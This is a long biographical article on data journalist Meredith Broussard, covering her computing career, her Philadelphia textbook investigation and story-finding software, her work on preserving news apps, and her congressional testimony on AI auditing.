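# Meredith Broussard: from software developer to professor of data journalism

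## Harvard, Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab: her years in computing

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist who writes about artificial intelligence and the people harmed by automated systems. She is a professor at New York University's Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute and research director of the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology, a field that involves building, studying or auditing technology for the public's benefit. Some online biographies still call her an associate professor, the rank she held in 2022, but her NYU faculty page listed her as professor in September 2026. She wrote *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) and *More Than a Glitch* (2023), both about what goes wrong when people trust computers too much, and she appears in the 2020 documentary *Coded Bias*. She was a software developer before she became a journalist.

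Broussard defines data journalism as finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI* (2025), she distinguishes it from computer-assisted reporting, the older name for reporting done with spreadsheets and databases. Data journalists do this too, but they also use features that web browsers make possible, such as interactive charts. Algorithmic accountability reporting investigates how automated systems make decisions about people and whom they harm. Broussard called it a "computationally intensive subfield of data journalism" in an interview with the reporter Julia Angwin, published by The Markup as *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Angwin had led one of the best-known investigations of this kind at the news organisation ProPublica in 2016. Her team examined COMPAS, a program that scored how likely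 an arrested person was to reoffend, and reported that it was biased against black defendants.

An investigation like that often requires reporters to write their own code to test somebody else's. Few journalists can do this, but Broussard could because of what she had learned in the 1990s.

### Computer science, then English

She entered Harvard College in 1991 and began in computer science. According to *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Harvard Magazine article based partly on an interview with her, she was one of only six undergraduate women majoring in the subject. She knew two of the others but never met the remaining three, who "felt like a rumor", she wrote in *Artificial Unintelligence*. She left the major and graduated in 1995 with a degree in English, having also taken courses in African American studies.

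Her shorter accounts give a different impression. Speaking to The Markup in 2022, she described being among six women majoring in computer science at Harvard, then moved on to her career as a professional computer scientist after graduation, without mentioning English. In the thesis, Broussard writes that she studied "computer science and English literature" in college, as if she had pursued the two together.

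These versions can all be true, since she studied computer science and later worked in it. But anyone who read only the 2022 interview would assume that she has a computer science degree, and she doesn't. Her "computer science training" consists of undergraduate courses followed by several years of paid work as a developer. These accounts don't make clear how many courses she took or in which year she changed. The missing degree matters less than it would today, because Harvard had no computer science concentration in the early 1980s. Margo Seltzer, who later taught the subject there, majored in applied mathematics, as she recalled in *Seltzer*, a 1997 profile in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

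Broussard is the only source for the figure of six. The nearest official count is from a few years later, in February 1998, when The Harvard Crimson's *Women in Science* printed registrar's figures showing 185 computer science concentrators, 15 percent of them women, or about 28. If Broussard meant the whole concentration, as Harvard Magazine's wording suggests, the number of women more than quadrupled within a few years, a big jump even though the web was making the subject popular at the time. If she meant only the students in her own year, six seems unremarkable, because 28 women across three class years is about nine per year. Either way, very few other women were studying computer science with her. Her comparison in the 2022 interview, six women in "a university of 20,000 students", slightly overstates the contrast, since that total includes the graduate schools and only undergraduates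 have concentrations.

### Testing the telephone network

After Harvard she took a job as a software developer at AT&T Bell Labs, the telephone company's research and development arm. Much of the staff at Bell Labs, which is remembered for inventions like the transistor, did more routine work. *The Boring Part of Bell Labs* (Elizabeth, 2025), a blog interview with the writer's father about his time in the applied division, describes "mundane, grinding work that supports moonshots". Broussard's job sounds closer to that side of the labs. She built automated testing systems for the telecommunications network, Harvard Magazine reported, and worked on AI projects.

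The telephone network of the 1990s ran on switches, large computers that connected callers to one another, and a mistake in a switch's software could cut off a great many people at once. Engineers therefore had to test each new version before they installed it. Testing by hand means dialling a number, listening for the right tone, checking that the call goes through and writing down the result, for every case. An automated system follows a script instead. It puts the switch into a known state, places a simulated call and records what happens, such as whether the switch gives a dial tone, whether the far end rings and whether the billing record is correct. It then compares each result with the expected one and flags any mismatch. Automation saves work because a repair to one feature can break another unnoticed, so engineers rerun the whole set of tests after every change. This is a general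 description of such systems, and Broussard has not said in her interviews which part of the network hers covered.

Broussard has said even less about her work on AI. Her thesis mentions only that she worked on "1990s-era AI" in the telecom industry and then moved to internet technology. The industry had been trying AI for a decade by then. Mantelman (1986), in *AI carves inroads*, surveyed its use in designing, testing and managing networks and found a variety of prototypes and a few finished products. A common kind of AI in those years was the expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts' knowledge. A telephone company's system might, for example, have a rule that if many lines in the same cable fail together, the fault is probably in the cable and not the telephones. Broussard's projects may well have been of this type, since she worked with expert systems years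 later when she built software for reporters, but this is a guess.

When Broussard learned to build databases in the 1990s, she told The Markup, her teachers had her store a person's gender as a Boolean, a field that can hold only a zero or a one. This was standard practice at the time. She now argues that gender should be stored as a string, a text field where people can enter whatever they want. She came to see the problem through questions about race on forms. As a black woman with a white parent, she used to get upset when no option matched her background.

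Her dates at Bell Labs are uncertain. She graduated in 1995 and, by her own account, was working as a journalist in 2000, so her work in computing must fit into about five years. The name "AT&T Bell Labs" suggests she was there early in that period, since the labs' journal carried AT&T's name until 1996 and Bell Labs' own name afterwards (Beebe, 2020, *A Complete Bibliography of AT&T Technical Journal, 1990–1996*). This is weak evidence, as people often go on using an employer's old name.

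### The MIT Media Lab

Even less is known about her time at the MIT Media Lab, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's centre for research on new uses of computers and media. Her NYU profile, the biography on her own website and the speaker's note for ONA18, a 2018 journalism conference, all say that she worked there as a software developer, but none gives a date, a project or a supervisor. Harvard Magazine's account of her career leaves the Media Lab out, and the introduction to her thesis mentions only the telecom industry and "internet technology", which may or may not refer to MIT. In the 2022 interview she placed the job after graduation, which puts it somewhere between 1995 and 2000.

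The MIT Media Lab was too large and varied for Broussard's duties to be inferred from its work. *Innovative Railroad Information Displays for Dispatch and Train Engineer Functions* (MacNeil, 1996), a funding proposal from the lab, counted 19 faculty, 14 full-time research and academic staff, 46 technical, administrative and support staff, and 124 graduate students in January 1996. Their projects ranged from opera and holography to wearable computers. One of the lab's consortia, News in the Future, worked with media companies on collecting and delivering news, but nothing connects Broussard with it.

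### Why she left

Broussard has explained her departure from computing in different ways. To Harvard Magazine she spoke mostly of loneliness. She said that it was exciting to be at college just as the web began, "but it was also deeply alienating", because so few people there were like her. As a black woman, she saw nobody ahead of her who looked like her or whose career she wanted to follow. She felt the same way at Bell Labs and eventually quit. In the 2022 interview she said that she left for "all of the typical textbook reasons that women leave STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), but did not list them. She was blunter on the podcast Getting Curious (2022), where she said that she "couldn't deal with the sexism" and that journalism was a much friendlier place to be female. She also joked that computer scientists make about ten times as much money as journalists.

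Isolation and sexism are different complaints, but none of the three interviews describes a particular incident or colleague at Bell Labs or the Media Lab, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble lay in how few women there were and how much in how people behaved. Broussard left computing twice. She gave up the concentration as a student but went back to computing for a living as soon as she had her English degree, so whatever was wrong at Harvard had not put her off the work itself.

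Some evidence from the time supports her account. In 1991, the year she arrived, a Harvard committee reported that women in the sciences suffered from an antiquated hiring system, poor relations with senior faculty and a sense of "professional isolation". *Women in the Sciences* (Graff and Wasserman, 1999) revisited the report eight years later and found that women still held only 11 of the 162 tenured posts in the natural sciences. Barbara Grosz, the computer science professor who had chaired the committee, told Graff and Wasserman that "women are by and large invisible to men". By 1999 she was the only tenured woman in her department.

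Harvard had only a couple of women on the computer science faculty while Broussard was a student, but their presence complicates the statement that there were no role models. Grosz was one, and Harvard hired Seltzer as a junior professor of computer science in 1992. Broussard's complaint was narrower, though, because she was looking for someone like herself, as a black woman, or for a career that she wanted to copy. Other women of those years had mixed experiences. Seltzer told The Harvard Crimson that Harvard was "as a rule" a wonderful place for women. In the same article Lori Park, who graduated a year after Broussard, said that it was sometimes hard to be female in computer science and that the subject had frustrated her until Seltzer took the time to help her.

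Women's share of computing jobs in the United States fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 25 percent around 2021, while their employment in other STEM fields edged up, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that Harvard Magazine cites. Broussard left computing during this decline. The Pew figures don't show how much of it came from women quitting, as she did, and how much from fewer women entering the field or men joining faster.

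Women made up 15 percent of Harvard's computer science concentrators in 1998 and 13 percent in 2010. That year, The Harvard Crimson interviewed more than a dozen women involved with the subject, and they disagreed about why there were so few. Some blamed the difficulties that women faced in the department, while others had found it welcoming. The share rose to a quarter by 2016, when The Harvard Crimson reported 87 women and 262 men, and to 38 percent in 2019–20. Stross (2008), in *What Has Driven Women Out of Computer Science?*, recalls that Ellen Spertus, a graduate student at MIT, wrote a 124-page paper on why only a fifth of the school's computer science undergraduates were women, and catalogued cultural biases that discouraged girls.

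*Gender and Computer Science at Harvard* (2017) looks more closely at the reasons, in the department that Broussard had left more than twenty years before. It drew on 417 survey responses from undergraduates, 113 of them computer science concentrators, and on 20 follow-up interviews. Women and men were equally interested in the subject, and among concentrators they were equally keen on a technical career. But women felt less comfortable approaching faculty and had less confidence in their technical abilities, and the department's largely male culture often made them feel unwelcome or excluded. This is close to what Broussard remembers, including that interest in the work was never the problem. The survey covered only students, so it could not include anyone who had taken a computing job and then quit, as Broussard did in the late 1990s.

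In a 1998 letter to The Harvard Crimson, Lilli Hornig, a former chair of a National Academy of Sciences committee on women in science, argued that discrimination at work, not family duties, held back women who were further on in their careers. Nearly 40 percent of women in academic careers were unmarried and had no small children, she wrote, yet they fared hardly any differently from the rest, and married women with children did better if anything. Her evidence came from universities, so it applies to Bell Labs only by analogy.

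All this makes Broussard's explanation believable but doesn't prove it. The explanation rests on her own memory, in interviews she gave some twenty years after the events, and a pattern among many women doesn't establish why one of them resigned. Her story is also only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often women leave computing for the reasons she gives.

Broussard had left technology by 2000. She writes in her thesis, "After a few years, I quit tech to become a journalist", without giving a reason. She started with feature writing and set programming aside because she did not know that anyone would pay her to do computer-assisted reporting.

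## Newspaper journalism, Temple University and software for reporters

Broussard wrote features for Harper's, Slate, The Washington Post and other publications. She also edited two anthologies about failed romances, *The Dictionary of Failed Relationships* (2003) and *The Encyclopedia of Exes* (2005). Kirkus Reviews described the second as the men's reply to a first volume written entirely by women. She later taught at the University of Pennsylvania.

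Broussard worked as a features editor at The Philadelphia Inquirer. She had left by 2012, when Penn Today's *Meredith Broussard of Penn Named 2012 USC Annenberg/Getty Arts Journalism Program Fellow* called her a former editor. The biographies that mention the job don't give its dates or the year she received her master of fine arts from Columbia University.

Broussard writes in her thesis that she has worked as an academic since 2006, but doesn't say where she started. It was most likely the University of Pennsylvania, where she taught creative and critical writing, though the university's page lists her courses only from 2011 to 2013.

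Around 2011 she noticed people were talking about "data journalism", and she began doing such investigations as a freelancer. The 2012 fellowship suited her mix of skills. It brought 15 arts journalists, web designers and developers, chosen from 257 applicants, into a temporary newsroom in Los Angeles to produce a project together. In 2013 she won what she describes as one of the first tenure-track posts devoted to data journalism. Her thesis doesn't name the university, but it was almost certainly Temple University in Philadelphia, where she was an assistant professor by July 2014.

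### The Story Discovery Engine

To find out whether Philadelphia's public schools had enough textbooks, Broussard built her first software for reporters. She called the design a Story Discovery Engine and based it on expert systems, a rule-based kind of AI that was common when she worked in telecoms.

A classic expert system answers questions in place of a specialist. A user enters the facts of a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and the program applies its rules to reach an answer, such as a diagnosis. Some promoters hoped these systems would replace doctors and lawyers. According to Broussard, they gave up after a few years because human knowledge is too complex for a simple set of rules.

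She kept the rules but dropped the requirement that the machine reach a conclusion. In a 2014 article for the American Journalism Review, Broussard described how an investigation often starts when a reporter sees a conflict between "what is" and "what should be". Her software looks for that conflict in roughly four steps:

1. The designer turns laws, policies and an experienced reporter's knowledge into rules about what should be. One rule might be that every pupil needs a copy of each book in the school's curriculum.
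2. The designer loads public data on what is, such as enrolment figures and book inventories.
3. The program applies the rules to one place at a time, here a school, and displays the results as charts and figures.
4. The reporter looks for something odd, decides whether it matters and goes out to investigate.

A data analysis usually produces one story. Broussard wanted a single analysis to produce dozens of displays, each of which might lead to a different story. She thought the same software could work in New York or Los Angeles once somebody loaded local data.

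The design works best on beats like education, where officials have already written down what should happen. But a school could obey every written rule and still fail its pupils, and the software would show nothing wrong. The software also needs accurate data, which Philadelphia didn't have.

### Stacked Up

The textbook project began when Broussard's son, then in first grade, had to list natural resources for homework. She suggested oil, gas and coal, and he told her that these were wrong because they weren't on the teacher's list. He would start taking standardised tests in third grade. Broussard had once taught students tricks for beating the SAT, the college admissions test, so she set out to find one for his tests. After six months she concluded that the trick was to read the right textbook.

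In *Why Poor Schools Can't Win at Standardized Testing*, published in The Atlantic, Broussard (2014) explained that the three companies that dominated the writing of standardised tests also published the textbooks. A pupil could therefore lose marks for not explaining an idea the way the textbook did. On one Pennsylvania test, third-graders had to write an even three-digit number and explain how they had found it. A correct answer without the concept the examiners wanted got one point out of two.

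She then asked whether each school had the books its pupils needed for the tests and, if not, how much the missing ones would cost. The school district couldn't tell her. An administrator said it had no list of which curriculum each school used. It did have a database called the Textbook Storage System, where schools were supposed to record their books, so Broussard worked out each school's curriculum from the titles on record and compared the number of copies with the number of pupils.

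In *Putting the Data Science Into Journalism* (Communications of the ACM, 2015), she said that she had needed to combine at least 15 datasets, whereas a single reporter can generally analyse only one. With a team of developers and a non-profit that has since closed, she built Stacked Up, a website where anyone could look up a school and see which books it had, which it lacked and what the missing ones would cost. Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE, 2013) dates its entry for the project to August 2013, so the six months of research must have begun by early that year, when she was probably still at Penn.

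A simplified version of the calculation shows why a total count of books isn't enough. The school and all the numbers in this table are invented.

| Subject | Pupils | Copies on record | Copies missing | Price per copy | Cost of missing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 100 | 60 | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Reading | 100 | 10 | 90 | $100 | $9,000 |
| Science | 100 | 130 | 0 | $90 | $0 |
| Total | | 200 | 130 | | $12,200 |

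The invented school has 200 books and needs 300, but it is 130 short because 30 of its books are spare science books, which are no use in a reading lesson. A reporter who saw this page would probably ask about reading first. If she visited and found 50 reading books in a cupboard, the bill would fall by $5,000, and her story would be partly about bad record-keeping instead of money.

Broussard's real example was Tilden Middle School, which had 117 eighth graders and 42 copies of their reading textbook. The 75 missing copies would have cost $8,606.25 at $114.75 each, according to The Philadelphia Citizen. The district allowed middle schools $30.30 per pupil that year for books in all subjects. That came to about $3,545 for Tilden's eighth grade, less than half the cost of the missing reading books.

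In 2012–13, the average Philadelphia school had 27 percent of the books in the recommended curriculum, and at least ten schools had none on record. Broussard estimated that buying the missing books would cost $68 million, or about $480 for each of the roughly 141,000 pupils in district schools. The district then cut its textbook budget to zero.

### How far to trust the 27 percent

The figure depends on the district's records, which Broussard called flawed. When she visited the Academy at Palumbo, a selective school, her printout showed no copies of its calculus textbook. Brian Cohen, a maths teacher, took her to a locked office, where they found 24 new copies in a box on the floor. The calculus teacher was using a different book, which wasn't on the printout. She had got her copies, through a friend, from a school that was closing.

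Broussard blamed this on staff cuts, which had left few people to count books and enter the numbers. She thought $68 million was more likely to be too low than too high, but later discoveries suggest that the district needed to spend less than that. In March 2015, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In cash strapped Philly school district a hidden treasure trove of books* (2015) reported that thousands of usable books were sitting in the basement of the district's headquarters. They came from schools that had closed two years earlier, at the end of the school year she had measured, so they don't disprove the 27 percent figure. But the district could have used them to fill some of the gap without buying anything. The district estimated that it saved more than $2 million by redistributing stored books, about 3 percent of Broussard's estimate.

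The district disputed that there was much of a shortage. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Warehoused books spur a world of comment* (2015), its spokesman, Fernando Gallard, said that the complaints he looked into were largely untrue or easy to fix. Jerry Jordan, the president of the teachers' union, asked whether teachers were just imagining that they had no books. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phila. schools have textbooks, can't find them* (2008), district officials had already said that they had enough textbooks for most high schools but were bad at tracking and distributing them.

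The 27 percent is best understood as the share of required books that the district had in its records. The share that pupils could use may have been higher, though nobody knows by how much. Either way, a district can't get books to the pupils who need them if it doesn't know which books it has.

Her claim that missing books explain low test scores is less well supported. Tilden's eighth-graders averaged 29.4 percent in reading, compared with 57.9 percent across the district, but Tilden is only one school, and poverty could account for both the missing books and the low scores. Broussard told The Philadelphia Citizen that pupils with all the right books would still need paper, pencils and lunch. HuffPost's *A story of dysfunction* linked her finding to the work of E. D. Hirsch, an education scholar who argued that reading tests partly measure what children already know about a subject. His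 argument makes her explanation more plausible, but it was about general background knowledge, while Broussard was making the narrower claim that pupils needed particular books from particular publishers.

### What changed in Philadelphia

Broussard opened her Atlantic article by saying that she had tried and failed to use big data to help repair her local schools. In 2013 she asked to present her findings to the superintendent. The district instead offered her a meeting with Stephen Spence, who was handling the opening and closing of schools alone. Principals emailed him a checklist with a box to tick if they had enough books, and he typed the answers into a spreadsheet.

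She also suggested that volunteers count the books by scanning barcodes with a $1.99 phone app. The district showed little interest. Gallard told The Philadelphia Citizen that a school might need paper more than books, and that only the principal would know.

The district improved its record-keeping in 2015. According to the Pennsylvania Auditor General's *Performance Audit* (2016), it bought 14 barcode scanners, catalogued the stored books, gave every school access to an online inventory and planned random checks. Sorting out the stored books had cost about $109,000 by that August. The new inventory was called the Textbook Storage System, the same name that appeared on Broussard's printout.

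There is little evidence that Stacked Up caused these changes. The audit's finding concerned books from the closed schools and did not mention Broussard's work. In December 2014, the commission that ran the district voted to hire a firm to count the books, five months after her Atlantic article and three months before The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the basement. Her article may have added to the pressure. Broussard (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence for Investigative Reporting*, cited the "social impact" of her stories as a reason for newsrooms to adopt the approach, but nothing in the district's response shows that the stories caused the reforms. Some University of Pennsylvania students later read about the software in her first book on AI and tried to sell a version to school districts.

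### Bailiwick

When Broussard presented the Story Discovery Engine, people kept asking whether it was a machine that produced story ideas. It wasn't, but after dozens of these conversations she decided to try building one. She also wanted to test the design on another subject, so she chose campaign finance and called the new system Bailiwick. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University supported the work with a research fellowship, and New York University, her next employer, paid the running costs.

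She started by interviewing leading campaign finance reporters, several of them at length at an annual data journalism conference. She asked how they worked, which tools they wanted and what stories they wrote, then looked through her notes for the most common types of story. In Stacked Up, the idea of what should be had come mainly from the district's own curriculum, but for Bailiwick she drew more on what experienced reporters had learned to look for.

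Next she drew a map of the people and organisations that mattered in these stories and matched each one to entries in several public datasets. Joining them was the main technical work, because campaign finance reporters usually search one dataset at a time. Bailiwick collected new filings from the Federal Election Commission every night and reloaded all the commission's data once a week. By January 1, 2017, it held 94.2 million records.

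Broussard says that editors and journalists used Bailiwick, which she takes as proof that it worked. Her one detailed example is an editor at a travel site who opened it during a talk she gave at Stanford. By the end of the question period, he had found a story idea about politicians' travel expenses and assigned it to a writer. The example shows that the software could quickly suggest a lead to someone who knew what interested his readers, but not how often reporters used it or how many stories they published as a result.

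Bailiwick took a year to plan and build, but Broussard shut it down after the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data in mid-2017. The cost of upkeep is a serious problem for such software. Stray (2019), in *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism*, argued that AI had produced few investigations partly because each story tends to be unique, so a newsroom can't spread the cost of a complex model across many stories. The Story Discovery Engine was meant to solve this by serving a whole beat. But a newsroom would have to keep paying someone to maintain it, and Bailiwick didn't last long enough to show whether the stories would be worth the expense.

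### Should software find the story?

Other people in journalism wanted software to do more. Their best argument is that no newsroom has enough staff to read every court filing, council paper and government dataset. Columbia Journalism Review's *An algorithmic nose for news* compared story-finding algorithms to a "data-driven sixth sense" that helps journalists decide where to look. One of its examples, a Swedish tool called Newsworthy, monitors open government data and picks out statistical oddities as leads. GIJN's *Beyond the Hype* noted that large newsrooms had also begun to generate routine sports and business stories automatically.

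AI4Reporters is a tool that produces tip sheets about possible stories. *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* tested the idea on reporters who cover lawmaking. The reporters liked the prospect of alerts about particular people, issues and bills, but some worried whether they could trust the tips, see where they came from and get them in time.

Broussard objected to letting software choose stories. "There's no such thing as a machine that comes up with story ideas", she told Communications of the ACM, adding that nobody should want one because computers are "insufficiently creative". She said a human reporter can see what is wrong with a situation, uncover the truth and put the facts in context. In her thesis, she adds that generative AI will write 25 almost identical stories from 25 similar sets of data, while a reporter will probably find a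 fresh angle on each.

In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Broussard's software also directs a reporter's attention, because its designer chose the rules and what to display. The main difference is that Newsworthy ranks the oddities and sends out the best ones, whereas reporters have to look for them in a Story Discovery Engine. Philadelphia had more than 200 schools, so a reporter with a week to spend on them might well have wanted a list of the ten most unusual.

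Part of her 2015 argument is now out of date, because machines can come up with story ideas. She accepts this in the thesis but calls their ideas "mediocre", a judgment she doesn't test. A fair test would give the same 25 datasets to reporters and to a current AI model, then ask editors to judge the ideas without knowing which came from the model.

*Tracking the newsworthiness of public documents* came fairly close to this. Its system predicted which local policy proposals in the San Francisco Bay Area would get news coverage, and expert journalists judged its choices. Its F1 score, which falls when a system picks dull items or misses interesting ones, was 68 percent, good enough to be useful as a filter. But the system learned from the San Francisco Chronicle's past coverage, so it may be worst at spotting the kind of story that the newspaper habitually missed.

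The most recent evidence from newsrooms supports parts of both positions. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in investigative journalism and found that the tools were especially good at finding leads in large collections of data. When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution investigated doctors' sexual misconduct, for example, machine learning narrowed over 100,000 regulatory documents to the roughly 6,000 most likely to describe a case. Argentina's Clarín lets readers turn any story into a summary, a timeline or a list of quotations, which automates some of the writing after a journalist has done the reporting. But CNTI also concluded that AI did not replace the core of investigative work, such as winning over sources and checking facts on the ground. It found custom tools more valuable than ready-made ones because investigations differ so much,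 which fits Broussard's experience and Stray's argument.

A review like this is better evidence of how newsrooms use AI than of what the newest models can do, because models have improved quickly and research takes time to publish. It can't settle whether computers are creative enough to have good story ideas. Broussard's stronger argument is that some facts aren't in any dataset. Software that read every record in Philadelphia would still have reported that Palumbo had no calculus books. It could have emailed Cohen to ask, but he didn't know about the books until he looked in the box.

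## New York University, public service and a late doctorate

Broussard moved from Temple to NYU in 2015 or 2016. Her biography for the Alpbach forum in Austria lists research awards from Temple in 2014 and 2015, and by September 2016 the programme of ONA16, a journalism conference, listed her as an assistant professor at NYU. By October 2019 she had become an associate professor, without a doctorate. The Alpbach biography mentions a 2019 fellowship but still gives her old title, so NYU probably promoted her that year. At American universities this promotion usually brings tenure, a permanent post.

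In July 2019 she also joined the board of the MuckRock Foundation, whose tools help reporters obtain and publish government documents.

### Why news apps disappear

Around the time of her move, Broussard began studying how to preserve news apps, websites like her own Stacked Up that let readers search the data behind a story. She published a paper on the problem in 2015 and two more with Katherine Boss, a librarian at NYU, in 2017 and 2018.

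A printed newspaper will last for decades on a dry shelf, but a news app needs several pieces of software to keep working together. When a reader picks a school, the browser sends a request to a server, where a program looks up the school in a database, builds a page and sends it back. That program relies on a particular version of a programming language, which relies on a particular operating system. After a few years, the makers stop fixing security holes in old versions, so the newsroom has to upgrade, and upgrading one piece can break another. If the developer has left and few people still read the story, it is cheaper to switch the app off.

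Ordinary web archives can't save most of these apps. The archives use crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. A crawler doesn't type the name of every school into a search box, so it copies the front page and misses the database. Someone who opened the archived copy later would see the search box but get no results.

Boss and Broussard looked to emulation as a way round this. An archive would save the database, the server's program and the exact versions of everything they rely on, then run them inside software that imitates the old computer. Broussard's 2019 fellowship at the Reynolds Journalism Institute supported her work on such an archive with Edward McCain, the institute's digital curator.

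Emulation preserves an app as it was on one day. It would have let a historian search Bailiwick's records of the 2016 election, but it couldn't have kept the app up to date. Emulation also requires the newsroom to hand over everything on the server, which developers often don't do. Broussard writes in her thesis that she published only the front end of Bailiwick, the part users see, because this is usually easier. Anyone who archived that code alone would have another search box with no data to search.

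By 2020 she had finished several archiving projects and gone back to studying AI. NYU lists her 2023 essay in the American Historical Review on the difficulty of preserving AI systems.

### The Alliance for Public Interest Technology

NYU launched its Alliance for Public Interest Technology in early 2020. Charlton McIlwain, a vice provost, had come up with the idea the previous summer with dozens of faculty members, according to EdScoop. NYU Tandon's *Tandon is a vital participant in NYU's new Alliance for Public Interest* describes it as a university-wide initiative of the provost's office, led by McIlwain and a steering committee. NYU said in an announcement carried by Newswise that the Alliance would support research, help a more diverse group of students enter the field and work with other institutions. On February 24, New America (2020) announced that NYU had joined its network of universities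 building up public interest technology.

None of these accounts names Broussard as a founder. She was research director by August 2021, when Harvard Magazine referred to her by that title. The NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology doesn't list each core team member's duties, but says the team coordinates projects across disciplines, supports faculty research and oversees work with the community. Its associates come from law, engineering, business, the arts and other parts of the university, so her job is probably more like supporting other people's research than running a laboratory. She also founded the NYU Institute for Public Interest Technology, a summer programme for early and mid-career scholars.

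### Testimony on banks and the cloud

Broussard first testified to the US House of Representatives' Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on October 18, 2019, at a hearing on how banks store data with cloud companies. In *Statement by Meredith Broussard* (2019), she explained that the cloud is "someone else's computer", usually in a warehouse that can flood or lose power. She also said that she had worked at Prudential Securities on Wall Street and at a start-up that managed documents for financial deals. Her usual biographies leave out both jobs. With these added, she seems to have held many jobs in her five or so years in computing.

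Compliance Week cited her figures showing that Amazon had 48 percent of the market and four companies together had 76 percent. She wanted regulators to visit cloud companies regularly and hire more people to do it. She argued that the companies' staff should learn financial regulation, just as people who run clinical trials have to learn privacy rules. She also said banks should explain in plain language what their AI was for and what data it had learned from. She supported a bill to give the regulators of credit unions and of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the same power over outside suppliers that bank regulators already had.

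Her main example was the theft of data on 100 million customers of Capital One, a bank that used Amazon's cloud. Federal examiners visited an Amazon site in April 2019 and didn't notice the breach. An Amazon employee escorted them, and they could read certain documents only on Amazon's laptops. This shows how little the examiners could see, but a freer visit might also have missed the theft, because the intruder got in through a firewall that Capital One had set up wrongly.

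### Testimony on auditing AI

Broussard told the task force in 2019 that audits of banks' models would "certainly be required in the near future". She testified again on October 13, 2021, and called a policy mandate "the missing link".

Her *Statement by Meredith Broussard* (2021) explained how a mandate could work. Each company would adopt written principles for using AI and sort its uses by risk, as the European Union had proposed. Unlocking a phone with your face is low risk because you can type a PIN if it fails. Police use of facial recognition on live video is high risk because the software misidentifies people with darker skin more often. Companies would have to register their high-risk systems and regularly audit how each one might fail and whom the failure would hurt.

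Ideally they would do this in a regulatory sandbox, a protected environment where a company tests its software for bias, fixes the code and retests it until the result is acceptable. Regulators could check the results without learning trade secrets. For example, an insurer's prices might be racially biased because it sets them by zip code, which is closely linked to race in much of the United States. The insurer might not suspect this because it collects no data on race. Testing in a sandbox would let it find and correct the bias.

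Broussard had a professional interest in the compulsory audits she argued for before the task force. She disclosed that she consulted for ORCAA, a company that audits algorithms, and was developing a sandbox with it.

Broussard had mentioned software that could test for 21 kinds of mathematical fairness. Bill Foster, the Democratic chairman, said he was "fascinated" to know which of them she would advocate, according to the House Financial Services Committee's transcript, *Beyond I, Robot* (2022). It was a good question because the definitions can conflict. Suppose a bank applies the same credit score cut-off to everyone. If one group has lower scores on average, the bank will approve a smaller share of that group, so it can't have both the same cut-off and equal approval rates. Until somebody chooses a definition, a company testing its code in a sandbox can't know when to stop fixing it.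 Broussard didn't choose one. She had told Harvard Magazine that summer that mathematical and social fairness are different things and that the right answer depends on context. Her position is reasonable, but it doesn't give regulators a number to enforce.

Anthony Gonzalez, the senior Republican, worried that too much regulation would have "a chilling effect" and that heavy rules protect big companies from start-ups. He and Foster also pointed to reports that financial apps had done better than traditional banks at getting pandemic loans to minority customers. That fits her plan, since an audit would presumably have shown it, but Gonzalez's point about cost is harder to answer because a start-up can't spread the price of an audit over millions of customers.

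Another member, Ayanna Pressley, asked whether the people writing these algorithms reflected the diversity of the country. Broussard said Silicon Valley's developers tended to be "very pale, male, and Yale". The federal figures she cited did not fully fit that description, because they showed that technology companies also employed a larger share of Asian Americans than private industry as a whole.

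The European Union made its proposal law in 2024, with both the high-risk category and the sandboxes that Broussard had praised.

### The NIST workshop and Coded Bias

A week after the second hearing, Broussard spoke at a workshop run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that develops technical standards. The agency was starting work on a framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI. The agenda from NIST (2021) lists her on an hour-long panel on October 20 about what makes an AI system trustworthy and how to measure it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft moderated, and the other speakers were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard and Kush Varshney of IBM.

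NIST intended the framework to be voluntary, so it could give companies the principles Broussard wanted but couldn't require audits. She writes in her thesis that several NIST employees told her *Artificial Unintelligence* had helped them get up to speed on AI. The agenda doesn't record what she said on the panel, and it is hard to know whether any of it made it into the framework's final text.

Far more people have probably seen her in *Coded Bias*, a documentary that premiered at the Sundance film festival in 2020 and later streamed on Netflix. It begins with Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who found that a facial recognition program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In the film, Broussard explains the history of AI. She told Harvard Magazine that a "really small and homogeneous group of people" had decided what counted as intelligence when the field began in the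 1950s, and got a lot of it wrong. The film received Emmy and NAACP Image Award nominations, according to the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, where she is on the advisory board. She has since appeared in another documentary, *Unknown: Killer Robots*.

### "Why don't you have a Ph.D.?"

When Broussard was waiting to be interviewed for her first tenure-track job, an older professor sat down, told her that she seemed like "a smart young lady" and asked why she had no doctorate. She replied that nobody offered one in data or computational journalism because there were no professors to teach it, and that if she got the job, she could eventually help start a programme. The professor seemed surprised but accepted this.

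Broussard tells the story in her thesis as an example of the routine sexism that women face in universities, especially women of color. Hers is the only account of the conversation. "Smart young lady" is condescending, but a hiring committee could fairly ask any candidate about not having a doctorate. Her answer was also a little too simple, because someone could already have earned a PhD in communication or computer science with a thesis on data journalism.

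The usual argument for requiring a doctorate is that professors do research as well as teach. A PhD shows that a person can find an unanswered question, choose a method and defend the result to specialists. It also prepares them to supervise doctoral students. A prize-winning investigation may take as much skill, but a reporter doesn't normally have to show how it adds to earlier scholarship.

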